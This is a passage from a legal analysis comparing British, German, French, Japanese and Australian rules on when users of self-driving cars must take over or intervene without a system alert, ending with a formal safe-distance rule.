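If *C*, *H* and *F* are equal, her threshold falls from a half to a third. She will now take over in some cases where the car would probably cope and taking over does more harm than good.

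This assumes that she already cares enough about the people she might hurt. A user who cares little about a stranger on the road, and a lot about the risk that a lorry will run into her if she brakes, may intervene too rarely, and the threat of punishment could correct that. But most people would stop for a casualty without a threat, and the few who need one would not be hard to identify in the Law Commissions' example. The problem is that the same threat would apply to everyone who was unsure what their car was about to do.

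The requirement to take only "reasonable" steps gives users some protection, because they would not be punished for leaving the car alone when taking over would have been unreasonable. But a user with two seconds to decide cannot know how a jury will later apply the word "reasonable", and would probably remember only that the law punishes people who do nothing.

### Who would carry the blame

The offence might also have let manufacturers rely on the user to make up for faults in the system. If a danger is obvious to a human, the system ought to have detected it, and many respondents did not think that failing to correct a serious software fault should be a crime. The law firm Mills & Reeve feared that the system and its user might each act as though the other was ultimately responsible for safety.

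Insurers such as Aviva and AXA were among those concerned about diluting the manufacturer's responsibility. They had a financial interest, since the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes insurers pay when a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself and lets them recover the money from whoever was at fault. But the Metropolitan Police shared the concern, as did FiveAI and Wayve, two developers of self-driving technology that might have been expected to welcome sharing the blame.

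A regulator could meet part of this objection by assuming, when it decides whether a car is safe enough for the road, that nobody will intervene. The manufacturer would then gain nothing from the duty at that stage. This assumption helps less after a crash. A company whose car has run over a casualty could point to a user who heard the shouting, and her trial might draw attention away from why the car failed to detect a person on the ground.

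Direct Line Group, another insurer, argued that the offence would put users in an impossible position. A user could be liable for the damage if she intervened and others decided that she should not have, or guilty of a crime if she did not intervene and they decided that she should have. The people deciding would have plenty of time and would know how things had turned out.

This would trouble the woman approaching the van more than the person in the crowd, who risks very little by stopping. In the same 2018 paper, the Law Commissions asked whether the law should treat a vehicle as still driving itself when someone takes over to mitigate a risk that the system caused and then fails to prevent the accident. That would protect people who responded to a real failure, but not those who took over from a car that was handling the situation safely, and a user often cannot tell which is the case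 until afterwards. Drivers can normally be at fault both for braking and for not braking, but they have been watching the road and have agreed to make such decisions. The law does not require the user-in-charge to do either.

### Rewarding people for not looking

Another law firm, Burges Salmon, pointed out that a test of actual awareness might encourage users to pay as little attention as possible, since those who don't notice a danger would not be criminally liable. For example, if two users let their cars run over a casualty in the same circumstances, the one who glanced up, saw the danger and froze would commit an offence, while the one who kept watching a film would not.

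Few people would watch a film just to stay ignorant, since films are enjoyable anyway and an inattentive user also risks her own life. English courts can also treat someone who deliberately shuts her eyes to an obvious fact as knowing it, so a user who heard the shouting and turned up the volume might still be liable. The objection about unfairness is harder to answer than the one about incentives. Criminal law often punishes people who know something and spares people who don't, but it does not usually give the second group explicit permission not to look.

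The obvious fix, punishing users who ought to have known of the danger as well, would require them to watch the road, since a person can only be at fault for not noticing something there if she should have been watching. The Automobile Association objected that expecting users to be aware of risks would make them a fallback for the system, and other respondents pointed out that it conflicted with letting them do other things. A test limited to users who knew of the danger therefore seems arbitrary, but widening it would remove their permission to look away from the road.

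This does not rule out every "ought to have known" test. In their 2022 final report, the Law Commissions recommended one for a different offence, being carried in a vehicle without a required user-in-charge. A passenger would be guilty if she knew or ought to have known that the vehicle needed a user-in-charge and had none. She can discover an empty driving seat without monitoring the traffic, but someone would have to monitor it to discover a casualty whom the car had failed to detect.

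### An offence of intervening

The law firm Weightmans proposed the reverse, making it an offence to intervene while the vehicle was driving itself. It also wanted the vehicle to ignore anything the human did with the controls until a handover was complete.

This would deal with needless interventions and give users a simple rule. It would also criminalise the person who stopped the car in front of the casualty, unless the offence had an exception for real emergencies. Such an exception would bring back all the arguments about what she knew and whether she was right. The technical half of the proposal conflicts with the UN regulation on lane-keeping systems, which lets the driver override the system at any time.

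The idea of locking the controls came up again in the Law Commissions' 2020 consultation. *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), their analysis of the responses, reports that Highways England wanted designers to prevent users from intervening until the car had offered control and the user had confirmed that she was taking it. Locking the controls prevents correct interventions as well as mistaken ones. Whether it saves lives depends on how often each occurs, and the balance shifts towards locking as systems improve. The Law Commissions settled for safeguards against unwitting take-overs, which still allow deliberate ones.

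### Safe enough without her

By December 2020, the Law Commissions were proposing that some Level 3 systems could count as self-driving, so users-in-charge now included people who might have to take over a moving car after a transition demand. Lawmakers and engineers in several countries had suggested that these people should also respond to certain events without a transition demand, and the Law Commissions examined each suggestion.

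The Law Commissions were surprised that SAE had chosen a burst tyre as its example of an evident failure. Burst tyres were involved in crashes that killed more than 700 people in the United States in 2017, and drivers who are already paying attention often panic and brake hard, which is the worst thing to do. A user who had been watching a film seemed even more likely to do so. A user would probably not notice people throwing rocks from a motorway bridge, and if she did, the right response might be to accelerate, swerve or brake. A siren is easier to notice, but a duty to respond to sirens would exclude deaf users and require a ban on loud music.

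More fundamentally, the Law Commissions objected that none of these categories seemed to rest on research into what people can reasonably be expected to respond to. A category such as "obvious circumstances" could grow to include almost anything a system could not handle, and then be used to blame users for the system's failures. The Commissions preferred the argument of researchers at the University of Warwick that a manufacturer may legitimately decide its system will not deal with emergency vehicles, but must then make sure the system can detect one and hand over control.

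They also separated transition demands from weaker alerts, which they called transition information. For example, a car that could continue in bad weather only at a reduced speed might suggest that the human drive instead. She could ignore the suggestion without legal consequences, so even some alerts would create no duty under this scheme.

Of the 84 respondents to the main question about human intervention, 50 agreed with the Law Commissions' approach and only six opposed it outright. That question covered several proposals, but the Law Commissions report that a great majority accepted the one about events the system had not flagged. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, a motor insurers' research centre, thought that expecting people to respond to emergency vehicles was incompatible with letting them do other things.

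The 2022 final report turned the proposal into a condition for calling a vehicle self-driving. A feature must be safe enough even if the human responds to nothing except a clear and timely transition demand. The Law Commissions were willing to disregard events such as a meteor strike or an aeroplane landing on the motorway. But if the system cannot handle a flood or an emergency vehicle, it must recognise this and issue a transition demand, and regulators should not authorise a feature that relies on the user to notice the hazard. The report's 75 recommendations do not include an offence of failing to avert a known risk.

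The 2022 condition does not show that such an offence would be wrong. It concerns what a regulator may count on before letting a car onto the road, while the 2018 question was whether to blame a person who knows that someone is about to be hurt. A building must have enough fire exits even if nobody inside behaves sensibly, but that does not excuse an occupant who ignores a child asking for help to reach one. Parliament could have adopted both the condition and the offence. The case for leaving out the offence therefore has to rest on the practical objections. The most serious seem to be the risk of harmful interventions and the conflict with permission to look away.

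### A fire in the cabin

The Law Commissions accepted that users should respond to some things without a transition demand. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents the car industry, had raised the case of a small fire inside the vehicle. The driving system might be unaffected at first and issue no alert, but the user could see smoke and smell burning.

The dynamic driving task, as the Law Commissions called it, covers monitoring the road and responding by steering, braking, accelerating, signalling or using the lights. Dealing with a fire is not part of that task, so they expected the user-in-charge, like any other passenger, to respond appropriately to one. They did not think this undermined the principle.

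A fire shows that the distinction is not clear-cut. The manufacturers expected the user to take control, pull over and then deal with the fire or get help. Since pulling over is driving and putting out a fire is not, the Law Commissions' principle implies that the user may have to reach for an extinguisher but has no responsibility for steering to the side of the road. This may not matter much in practice, since people in a burning car have every reason to stop it. But it suggests that an event falls outside driving only if the user can deal with it without touching the controls, which is true of few dangers on the road.

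### What the Automated Vehicles Act protects

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, contains the rules for the user-in-charge.

Under section 46, a person is a user-in-charge if she is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it. The vehicle must also have an authorised feature designed for use with a user-in-charge, and that feature must be engaged. If she brakes or steers enough to take control, she stops being a user-in-charge.

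Under section 47, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", which includes the use of signals and lights. The protection can continue after she takes over if an offence results from something the vehicle did earlier, unless her own driving also contributed by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

Section 54 makes clear that the immunity covers the main driving offences. It adds a provision to the Road Traffic Act 1988 that treats offences such as dangerous and careless driving as arising from the way a vehicle is driven. While the immunity applies, the person who hears the bystanders and does nothing therefore commits neither dangerous nor careless driving, and nor does the woman who watches her car approach the van. Section 47 does not make the immunity depend on what they knew.

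Section 48 sets out the exceptions:

| When the immunity does not apply | The condition |
|---|---|
| After a transition demand | The transition period has ended, and the offence does not result from the vehicle breaching certain requirements of its authorisation |
| Stopping or parking | The offence arises from where the vehicle has stopped, and the user has chosen to leave it there |
| Tolls and charges | Nobody has paid a toll or charge for entering or staying in an area |
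| Tampering | Deliberate interference with the vehicle's equipment has let the feature run outside its authorised places and circumstances, and the user did this or knew about it |

None of these exceptions depends on noticing a danger. The exception for transition demands comes closest, but it applies only after the period has ended. If a demand gives the woman ten seconds and she sees the van after three, she is still immune for the remaining seven, unless she takes control.

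The tampering exception is narrow because the Law Commissions did not want users to lose their immunity through an honest mistake about the system's limits. They had considered making immunity depend on engaging the system according to its terms of use, as French law does. But they feared that manufacturers would write ever longer lists of conditions, leaving users to decide, for example, whether rain was moderate or heavy. If a car could not drive itself in heavy rain, they wanted it to be impossible to switch the system on in those conditions. They thought users should lose immunity only if they cheated, such as by aiming a hairdryer at a temperature sensor to start a system designed not to work in freezing weather. Under the Act, a user who merely notices snow and wonders why the car has not handed over control keeps her immunity.

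The immunity can be hard to establish in practice, though. Under section 51, a person who relies on it must prove that she was a user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the exception for an expired transition demand does not apply. If the car did not flag a danger, she may therefore have to prove that it gave no alert. She is unlikely to manage this without the car's records, which someone else will usually hold.

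### Still a driver for other purposes

Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of any enactment, subject to the immunity in section 47. The two provisions are compatible because section 49 lets the law apply to what she herself does, without treating her as having caused movements of the car that she did not cause. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so she still needs a licence and must be sober. If she climbs into the back seat, she is still treated as the driver until somebody else takes her place or the feature disengages.

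The Act also makes it an offence for a user-in-charge to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. She is guilty if, when the feature was engaged, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle's state made it dangerous to use in that way. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. Parliament was therefore willing to hold her to an objective standard, but on a matter she can check before she looks away. If she engages the feature with a door hanging loose, she may be guilty. If a lorry knocks the door loose halfway through the journey and she notices, the new offence does not apply, because the test covers the vehicle's state when the feature was engaged.

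### Whether deliberate inaction could still be a crime

During the 2018 consultation, the Faculty of Advocates suggested that Scotland did not need a new offence for the worst cases, because exceptionally blameworthy inaction might already amount to the common law offence of culpable and reckless conduct. According to the Law Commissions, Sally Kyd, a law professor at the University of Leicester, thought that English law could also handle the casualty case. Both wrote before the Act created its immunity.

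In England, if the casualty died, the most likely charge would be gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecution would have to show that the user owed the victim a duty of care, that she breached it and caused the death, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, and that her conduct was bad enough to be criminal. The duty would be difficult to establish. One argument for it relies on *R v Miller*, the case of the smouldering mattress, because the user, like the defendant there, started something without meaning any harm and then learned that it had become dangerous. The argument against it is that the danger comes from a fault in a system that a regulator has approved, not from her carelessness.

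If the casualty survived, a prosecutor could not charge manslaughter but might use section 35 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, which was written for horse-drawn traffic. It applies to anyone "having the charge of any carriage or vehicle" who causes bodily harm by, among other things, "wilful neglect". That wording closely fits a user-in-charge who ignores a casualty.

Section 47 might bar any of these charges. If the user's crime consists of not braking, it seems to arise from the way the vehicle was driven, and she is immune. But a court might read those words as covering only offences about standards of driving, and find that her crime arises from her own decision to let someone die. The wider reading might protect her from a murder charge even if she recognised the victim as an enemy and was glad to let the car continue. Parliament can hardly have wanted that, which makes the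 narrower reading attractive.

The narrower reading also has a drawback. If the immunity does not cover serious common law offences, a frightened user who froze could face a manslaughter investigation, although a jury would have to find her failure truly exceptional before convicting. Under the Law Commissions' proposal, users would at least have known in advance what they had to do. Without it, the people who behave worst may still be guilty of an offence, but it is unclear which one.

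### What remains undecided about handover

The Act did not come fully into force when it was passed, and in June 2025 the government announced that it aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Nobody can be a user-in-charge under section 46 until there are authorised vehicles. Until then, a person who lets a car steer itself on a British road remains its driver and cannot rely on the immunity.

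The Department for Transport was still gathering evidence about the detailed rules in early 2026. The length of the transition period depends on the requirements attached to each authorisation. Sections 46 to 49 specify neither this length nor what users may do while the car drives. The Law Commissions wanted to ban sleeping and hand-held phones at first, and to allow built-in screens only if they cut out when a transition demand begins. Section 50 lets the Secretary of State change or clarify how existing traffic laws apply to the user-in-charge.

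The length of the transition period also matters for unflagged dangers. In 2020 the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research cited studies in which drivers needed 15 to 40 seconds to become aware enough of the traffic to make a correct evasive decision. If regulators chose 30 seconds, a car at 100 km/h would travel more than 800 metres in that time. The user's screen would be off and she would be looking at the road, so she might well see a danger that the car had missed. But until the period ended or she took control, she would keep the immunity she had while watching a film.

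## Laws that require action without an alert

Unlike Britain, Germany requires the driver of a car with a Level 3 system to take over in some situations even if the system has not asked her to. This duty has been in section 1b of the German Road Traffic Act since June 2017.

The section begins with a permission. According to the text in Haufe's *§§ 1*, a legal publisher's copy of the Act, the driver may turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car while the system drives. But she must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, meaning ready to perceive, so that she can take over whenever the Act requires it. She must do so without delay if:

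1. the system asks her to; or
2. she recognises, or obvious circumstances mean that she must recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

*Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the German federal government's review of its automated driving rules, explains that lawmakers wanted to settle when a driver could look away without being negligent. The duty to act without a request from the system limits that freedom.

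The Act's term "highly or fully automated" covers only SAE Level 3 systems, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. A government bill from early 2026 would shorten the term to "automated". The bill had not become law when the research service finished the paper on 28 May 2026.

### Knowing and having to know

Suppose a manufacturer has designed its system for dry motorways, and it begins to snow. A driver who sees the snow and remembers that the system is not meant for it must take over. This part of the rule is subjective, because it depends on whether she actually recognised both the snow and what it means for the system.

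Another driver sees the same snow but never learned about the limit. She does not realise that the conditions for using the system are no longer met, but a court applying an objective standard could still find that she should have. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017) includes the opinion of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. The Bundesrat understood the bill to require drivers to find out in advance where they may use the system. If so, never having opened the manual would hardly excuse her. But the Bundesrat also worried that drivers, as laypeople, would not know which of the manufacturer's statements they could rely on.

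The Act does not specify how many seconds a driver has to take over. The Bundesrat wanted the law to allow at least a human reaction time, which it put at 1.5 to 2 seconds plus a safety margin. The government replied that "without delay" was an established legal term meaning without culpable hesitation. A court can therefore allow a driver more time when she has more to take in, which seems sensible because people regain awareness of the traffic slowly.

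If the system makes no request, it is hard to say when the driver's time to take over began. In the snow, it began when she recognised the problem or should have, and the car records neither moment. Section 63a of the Act requires the car to store the time and its position when control passes between the driver and the system, when the system asks the driver to take over and when a technical fault occurs. A car that drives on into the snow without a request or a fault need not store anything. The Bundesrat had asked for more data, including the reason for each request, but the government refused, to keep data collection to a minimum.

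### What is obvious to someone watching a film

The Bundesrat's main objection to "obvious circumstances" was that what is obvious depends on how closely the driver must pay attention, which the bill did not specify. If she must watch the road all the time, it is obvious when the system misses a road sign and starts to speed. If she must watch only some of the time, a sudden snowfall may be obvious but a missed sign is not. If she may turn away completely, perhaps nothing is obvious until all the car's warning lights are flashing. The Bundesrat asked for examples in the Act itself.

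The government partly agreed and said it would consider adding a new first paragraph. The Act as passed has such a paragraph, which permits the driver to turn away and requires her to stay ready to perceive, but it contains no examples. It is also circular, because the driver must be attentive enough to fulfil her duty to take over, and that duty extends to obvious circumstances, but what counts as obvious depends on how attentive she must be.

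One option is to treat a circumstance as obvious if it would get the attention of a driver who was doing only what the Act allows. If she may turn away from the traffic, she cannot be at fault for missing a road sign, since she would have to watch the traffic to see it. She has no such excuse for ignoring flashing warning lights. Snow is a harder case, because someone watching a film might notice the wipers or the change in the light, or might notice nothing for several minutes. The driver would not have to look for problems, but she would not be allowed to make herself unable to notice them, for example by sleeping or by wearing headphones that block out every sound.

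A court could be stricter and expect the driver to look up from time to time. She would then notice more snowstorms, but it's unclear how often she would have to look. A car at 100 km/h covers almost 1.7 kilometres in a minute, so she would miss a lot if she looked up only once a minute. If she had to look up every few seconds, she would be supervising the car.

The lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, in a chapter of Kischel and Rodi's *Driving without a Driver* (2023), warns that a vehicle's technical level, such as its SAE level, does not in itself create a binding standard of conduct. He adds that traditional duties of care leave judges a great deal of freedom, although judges are unlikely to have the technical knowledge to decide how much care a new technology requires. The phrase "obvious circumstances" gives them similar freedom, and the government's review accepts that they must judge each case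 individually.

They can't have had many cases to judge. When the government published its review in April 2021, nobody had yet registered a car with such a system in Germany. Mercedes-Benz and BMW later obtained approval for Level 3 systems, but according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, both announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand.

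The car's keeper is liable to people injured in a crash even without being at fault, so their claim against the keeper does not depend on what "obvious" means. The meaning matters most to the driver, who is liable only if at fault.

### A bad decision on a dry motorway

The woman approaching the van may have no duty under section 1b, even if she is certain that the car is braking too gently. The section does not mention danger, and if her system is designed for dry motorways in daylight and she is on one, the conditions for its use still exist. But if the car leaves the motorway for an empty slip road where the system is not meant to work, she must take over without delay, even though nobody is at risk.

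The Bundesrat noticed this gap in 2017. It pointed out that a system used as intended could still face a danger it could not avert without the driver. It therefore suggested a further ground for taking over, which would apply when the driver recognised, or had to recognise because of obvious circumstances, that she needed to take control to avert a present danger. The government only referred to its answer about obvious circumstances, and section 1b does not include the suggested ground.

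A court might fill the gap by holding that a faulty system is no longer in its intended use. This works well if a sensor has failed, since no manufacturer intends people to rely on a broken sensor, but badly if every component is functioning and the system has misjudged how hard to brake.

The general rules of the road could also support a duty to intervene. Under German law, the user of a Level 3 system remains the car's driver. The road traffic regulations, as printed in Degener's *Die Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2024), require everyone in traffic to behave so that they do not harm or endanger anyone else. Section 1b allows the driver to turn away, but it does not expressly allow her to ignore what she sees when she turns back. However, the Bundesrat read the list of grounds for taking over as exhaustive, and lawmakers left the list unchanged after hearing about the gap. The general rules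 seem a reasonable basis for a duty if she knows that the car is about to hit someone. They are a poor basis for blaming her for a danger she didn't notice, because she could avoid that blame only by watching the road.

Tying the duty to the conditions for use also lets manufacturers influence how far it extends, since they write the description of intended use. When the Bundesrat raised this concern, the government answered that the description must respect the Act's requirements, and that a manufacturer who wrote it too narrowly would lose sales. The risk of lost sales may deter the most restrictive descriptions, but a company can still advertise that drivers are free to look away and state the limits only in the manual, where fewer customers will read them.

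### Burst tyres, sirens and police officers

Other rules name particular events. SAE's taxonomy, which is not a law, names a burst tyre. According to the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, SAE reasons that the user can feel a blow-out because the car handles so badly afterwards. The user should then switch on the hazard lights and pull over to the nearest shoulder.

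This is a sensible example of something a person can notice without looking at the road. The Law Commissions objected that the person would find it difficult to react well, and thought the driving system would be better placed to do so.

French law concentrates on the police and emergency services. A draft that France sent to the European Commission in December 2020 required users to be able to take control immediately to obey an official's order to stop, follow a traffic officer's instructions or make way for an emergency vehicle. Under Article L123-1 of the French Highway Code, added in 2021, the driver is normally not criminally responsible for how the system drives, but becomes responsible if the car disregards police instructions or an emergency vehicle's right of way.

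Users are more likely to notice a siren than a police officer. An officer raising a hand at the roadside makes no sound, and the badge that French law requires the officer to wear is visible only to someone looking out of the window. Anyone who sees the officer can easily obey, so the difficulty is in noticing, which is the reverse of the problem with the tyre.

In a 2021 policy proposal, Australia's National Transport Commission combined the two approaches. It recommended that users stay vigilant for requests from the system, mechanical failures and emergency vehicles, and regain control "without undue delay" when required. This standard is more lenient than a duty to act immediately, but the Law Commissions objected that a court might struggle to decide what delay was undue. That is a serious problem if the answer determines whether someone has committed a crime. The vigilance requirement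 is also awkward because staying vigilant for an ambulance is similar to watching the road.

Japan's approach resembles Germany's. Amendments that took effect in April 2020 allowed Level 3 cars on public roads and included rules for monitoring whether drivers use the systems as intended, as the German government noted in its review. A driver may not use the system outside its approved conditions. While the system drives, the driver may look at a phone or screen only if they could immediately recognise that the conditions had lapsed or the car had become defective, and take control. So a Japanese driver also has to notice a change that the system may not have flagged, but this duty covers lapsed conditions and defects, not dangerous decisions by a system working normally.

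Lawmakers can't rely on a person to hear the siren when a vehicle has no driver. According to a Bundestag document, in 2021 the Bundesrat wanted driverless vehicles to have equipment that ensured they obeyed police officers' signals and gave way to vehicles with flashing blue lights and a siren. If engineers can build such equipment for a driverless bus, leaving the task to a person watching a film in a car is harder to justify.

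### Whether a person could notice what is on the list

The Law Commissions objected more broadly that such lists may be based on a system's limitations rather than on what a person can notice. For example, a manufacturer whose system cannot recognise police officers has an obvious interest in a rule that requires users to look out for them.

The objection is strongest against the French duty to obey officers' signals. It is weaker against SAE's burst tyre, because SAE at least gives a reason to think that the user will notice. It is weakest against the German rule, because the word "obvious" in effect excludes whatever a driver could not perceive. For example, a system may work only on roads its maker has mapped, but a driver cannot see where the map ends, so she has no duty to notice it. However, she learns exactly what the word excludes only if a court decides her case.

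There is also a good argument for keeping this limited human safeguard. To decide whether to brake for the van, the woman has to predict what the car will do in the next two seconds. A driver who sees snow only has to know that the system is not meant for snow, and she can usually take over calmly because snow rarely makes a safe road dangerous within two seconds. The harm of a needless intervention, *C* in the earlier calculation, is therefore small. A duty based on conditions avoids much of the danger that British respondents saw in a duty based on the user's own perception of risk, but only because it leaves out cases like the van.

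Requiring drivers to act without an alert can do harm if regulators rely on it to approve less reliable systems. Suppose that a system fails to recognise that it has left its operating limits on 100 of every million journeys, and that drivers notice and take over properly on 40 of them, leaving 60 uncorrected failures. If a regulator relies on the drivers and approves a system that fails on 200 journeys per million, and drivers correct the same proportion, 120 uncorrected failures remain. That is more than the 100 that would have remained if the regulator had kept the old limit and no driver had intervened. In general, if drivers correct a proportion *s* of failures, the safeguard does more harm than good once regulators tolerate more than 1/(1 − *s*) times as many failures, or about 1.7 times as many when *s* is 40%. This ignores any harm from needless interventions, which would make the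 result worse.

The text of German law addresses this risk. Under section 1a, the system must comply with the traffic rules, recognise when the driver needs to take over and tell her early enough to do so. It must also alert her if she uses it in a way that conflicts with the manufacturer's description. The driver's duty to act on obvious circumstances adds to these requirements, so a manufacturer can't use it to justify a system that doesn't detect snow. Germany has combined a demanding standard for the system with a duty for the driver, whereas Britain adopted only the standard. After a crash, though, the manufacturer may still blame the driver by arguing that the snow was obvious.

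### Driver assistance needs no alert

Unlike the people covered by the rules on "obvious circumstances", a person supervising a Level 2 system may not look away. This follows from a rule much older than automation, the first sentence of the German road traffic regulations, which requires constant care from everyone who takes part in traffic.

An alert is useful to this driver, but the duty exists with or without one. If the woman had been using a Level 2 system, she would have been at fault as soon as she started watching the film, before the van came into view. She could not argue that the conditions for use still existed, because a supervising human must correct the system's mistakes wherever they occur. Showing that the van was hard to notice for someone looking at a screen would not help her much either. The government's review confirms that turning away while using driver assistance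 can still count as negligence.

The driver might still defend a short delay. If the car has begun to brake, a careful driver could reasonably wait a moment to see whether it brakes harder, especially with a lorry close behind. But she has to be watching the road when she makes that decision, and she is responsible if she waits too long.

Most drivers who let a car steer itself in Germany probably have to watch the road continuously and intervene without an alert, since Level 3 systems never reached the roads in significant numbers. Some of them may not know this. In 2017 the government warned that companies' promises and advertisements about partly automated systems could mislead consumers. Hilgendorf noted the arrival of Level 2 cars that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. A driver in such a car may feel much like the user of a Level 3 system, but she must still watch the road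 at all times. The test-track experiments suggest that even drivers who are watching the road will sometimes fail to intervene.

### The technical supervisor

Germany also has a law on autonomous driving, which the Bundestag passed on 20 May 2021 (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). It allows driverless vehicles to operate in areas that the authorities have approved, and requires a technical supervisor for each vehicle. Hilgendorf explains that the supervisor must be a human being who can approve manoeuvres for the vehicle or deactivate it while it is operating, typically from a control centre.

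One might expect a trained professional at a desk to have a broader duty than a driver watching a film. In fact it is narrower. Section 1f gives the supervisor four tasks:

| What the vehicle does | What the supervisor must do |
|---|---|
| It proposes another manoeuvre and supplies the data needed to judge it | Approve the manoeuvre if it does not endanger traffic |
| It indicates that the supervisor needs to deactivate the driving function | Deactivate it without delay |
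| It sends signals about the condition of its own equipment | Assess them and take any safety measures needed |
| It enters its minimal risk condition, for example by stopping at the roadside | Contact the passengers without delay and make the scene safe |

Each of the supervisor's tasks begins with something the vehicle does or signals. Assessing the condition of the equipment leaves the most room for judgement, since a worrying reading may call for action before any alarm. But section 1f does not require the supervisor to watch for dangers that the vehicle has missed, and it has no equivalent of "obvious circumstances".

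This makes sense if the supervisor is not there to watch the road. Developers told the Law Commissions that remote assistants in Britain would likewise wait for alerts instead of monitoring each vehicle. An assistant might help a vehicle identify an unexpected object, or check through its cameras whether it could slowly mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass. Several developers said that a vehicle would not really be driving itself if safety depended on a person watching a screen and stepping in during an emergency. The Law Commissions agreed that the test for self-driving should be the same whether the human is inside the vehicle or elsewhere. In Germany, a separate regulation issued in July 2025 covers people who steer vehicles remotely.

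Hilgendorf doubts whether people are well suited to supervising driverless vehicles, since an AI system could in principle answer many queries at once without getting tired. He suggests several reasons for still requiring a human: nobody has yet shown that AI can do the job almost without error, the public might not accept vehicles controlled only by AI, and a machine cannot be liable for damages. Holding a person liable provides someone to pay damages but does not make that person better at noticing danger.

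The hard case arises when a supervisor happens to see on a camera feed that a shuttle that has sent no signal is moving slowly towards someone lying in the road. She can deactivate it, and the person will probably die if she does not, but none of the four tasks in section 1f requires her to act. If she did nothing, a prosecutor would have to rely on the general criminal law, perhaps arguing that her job gave her a special responsibility for the people around the shuttle, as the gatekeeper's job did at the level crossing.

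## When the system's choice counts as wrong

A supervisor who stops a shuttle in front of someone lying in the road has plainly corrected a mistake. It is harder to judge a car that does something its occupant would not do but that might work. Whether an intervention is missed or needless depends on how well the system would have handled the situation, so someone has to decide which of the system's choices count as good.

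In the earlier example of the woman and the van, her car is travelling at 100 km/h and the van is stationary 120 metres ahead. The car has calculated that it can avoid a collision by braking in its lane. It will brake at 2 m/s² for two seconds, because a lorry is close behind, and then at 4.5 m/s², which should stop it between five and six metres short of the van. The woman would rather swerve into the next lane.

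The van is towing a low, empty trailer that sticks out seven metres behind it, and the car has not detected it. A motorcyclist is coming up in the next lane at 120 km/h, 15 metres behind. The car has detected him, but the woman has not noticed him. If nobody intervenes, the car will hit the trailer at about 13 km/h.

### Four faults, and which of them a person could detect

The system may miss an object, wrongly predict what another road user will do, weigh the possible harms badly, or run outside its operating limits. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, group mistakes into two broader categories, sensing errors and planning errors. They also point out that bad software logic can make a car crash even when every component works.

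The trailer is a missed object. A person in the seat can often see such an object but can't tell that the car has missed it, because braking for the van looks much like braking for the trailer. The boxes that Wang and colleagues projected around detected objects would help only if she noticed that the trailer had none.

The fault would be a misprediction if the car predicted that the lorry driver would brake when it braked, but he was looking at his phone. People have some advantage in predicting behaviour because they know a lot about other people, and may guess from a turned head that a pedestrian is about to step out. But the car's driver can't see its predictions, and she usually learns that one was wrong only once the other person has done something else, which leaves her little time.

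Bad weighing is almost impossible to detect from a single decision. Suppose the car has to weigh a fairly likely bump from the lorry against an unlikely but much worse crash into an occupied van. If its designers gave the two harms nearly equal weight, it will brake too gently. The woman experiences only this one decision, and to her it feels the same as braking gently for a good reason. Engineers might find the fault by examining thousands of similar decisions.

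Running outside the operating limits is the easiest fault to notice when the limit is something like snow, so German law can attach a duty to it. This fault also tends to cause the others. For example, a car may start to miss objects in heavier rain than its makers planned for.

So an attentive person might notice a missed object or a breached limit, will occasionally anticipate a wrong prediction, and has almost no chance of catching bad weighing. The ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026) address all four faults, but they place the demands on the vehicle. Under them, a self-driving vehicle in Britain should predict, detect and respond to hazards, seek to minimise the potential for harm, and drive itself only within the limits its makers designed it for.

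### Judging the brake and the swerve

The simplest way to judge the system's choice is by its outcome, but the outcome depends heavily on luck. The car braked and hit a trailer, so by this test it chose badly. If the trailer had been five metres long, the same braking would have stopped the car about half a metre short of it, and nobody would have complained. The outcome of braking also means little without a comparison to the outcome of swerving, which nobody has seen.

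A careful and competent driver would probably have stayed in the lane too, after checking the mirror and seeing the motorcyclist. But she would have noticed the trailer and braked harder at the start. Even if she took a full second to react, she could have stopped before reaching it by braking steadily at about 4.6 m/s². By this standard, the car was right to stay in its lane and brake, but it braked too gently.

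If the standard is instead the best option given what the system had sensed, the car did nothing wrong, because according to its sensor data the plan avoided the van, the lorry and the motorcyclist. This is the fairest test of the planning software, but it is far too lenient as a test of the whole car. A manufacturer could make more of its cars' choices count as correct by fitting worse sensors, since the cars would then have less information to misuse. The test only works alongside a separate standard for what the car should have sensed.

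These verdicts don't establish whether the woman was reasonable to disagree with the car's choice, because sensible people can disagree with a choice that turns out to be right.

### A formal rule for keeping a safe distance

The remaining standard is a rule precise enough for a computer to check, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors proposed. They tried to express mathematically the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They started from five common-sense rules, including that drivers should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

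For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* before it starts to brake, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at *B* at most. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before braking, the next gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the front car.

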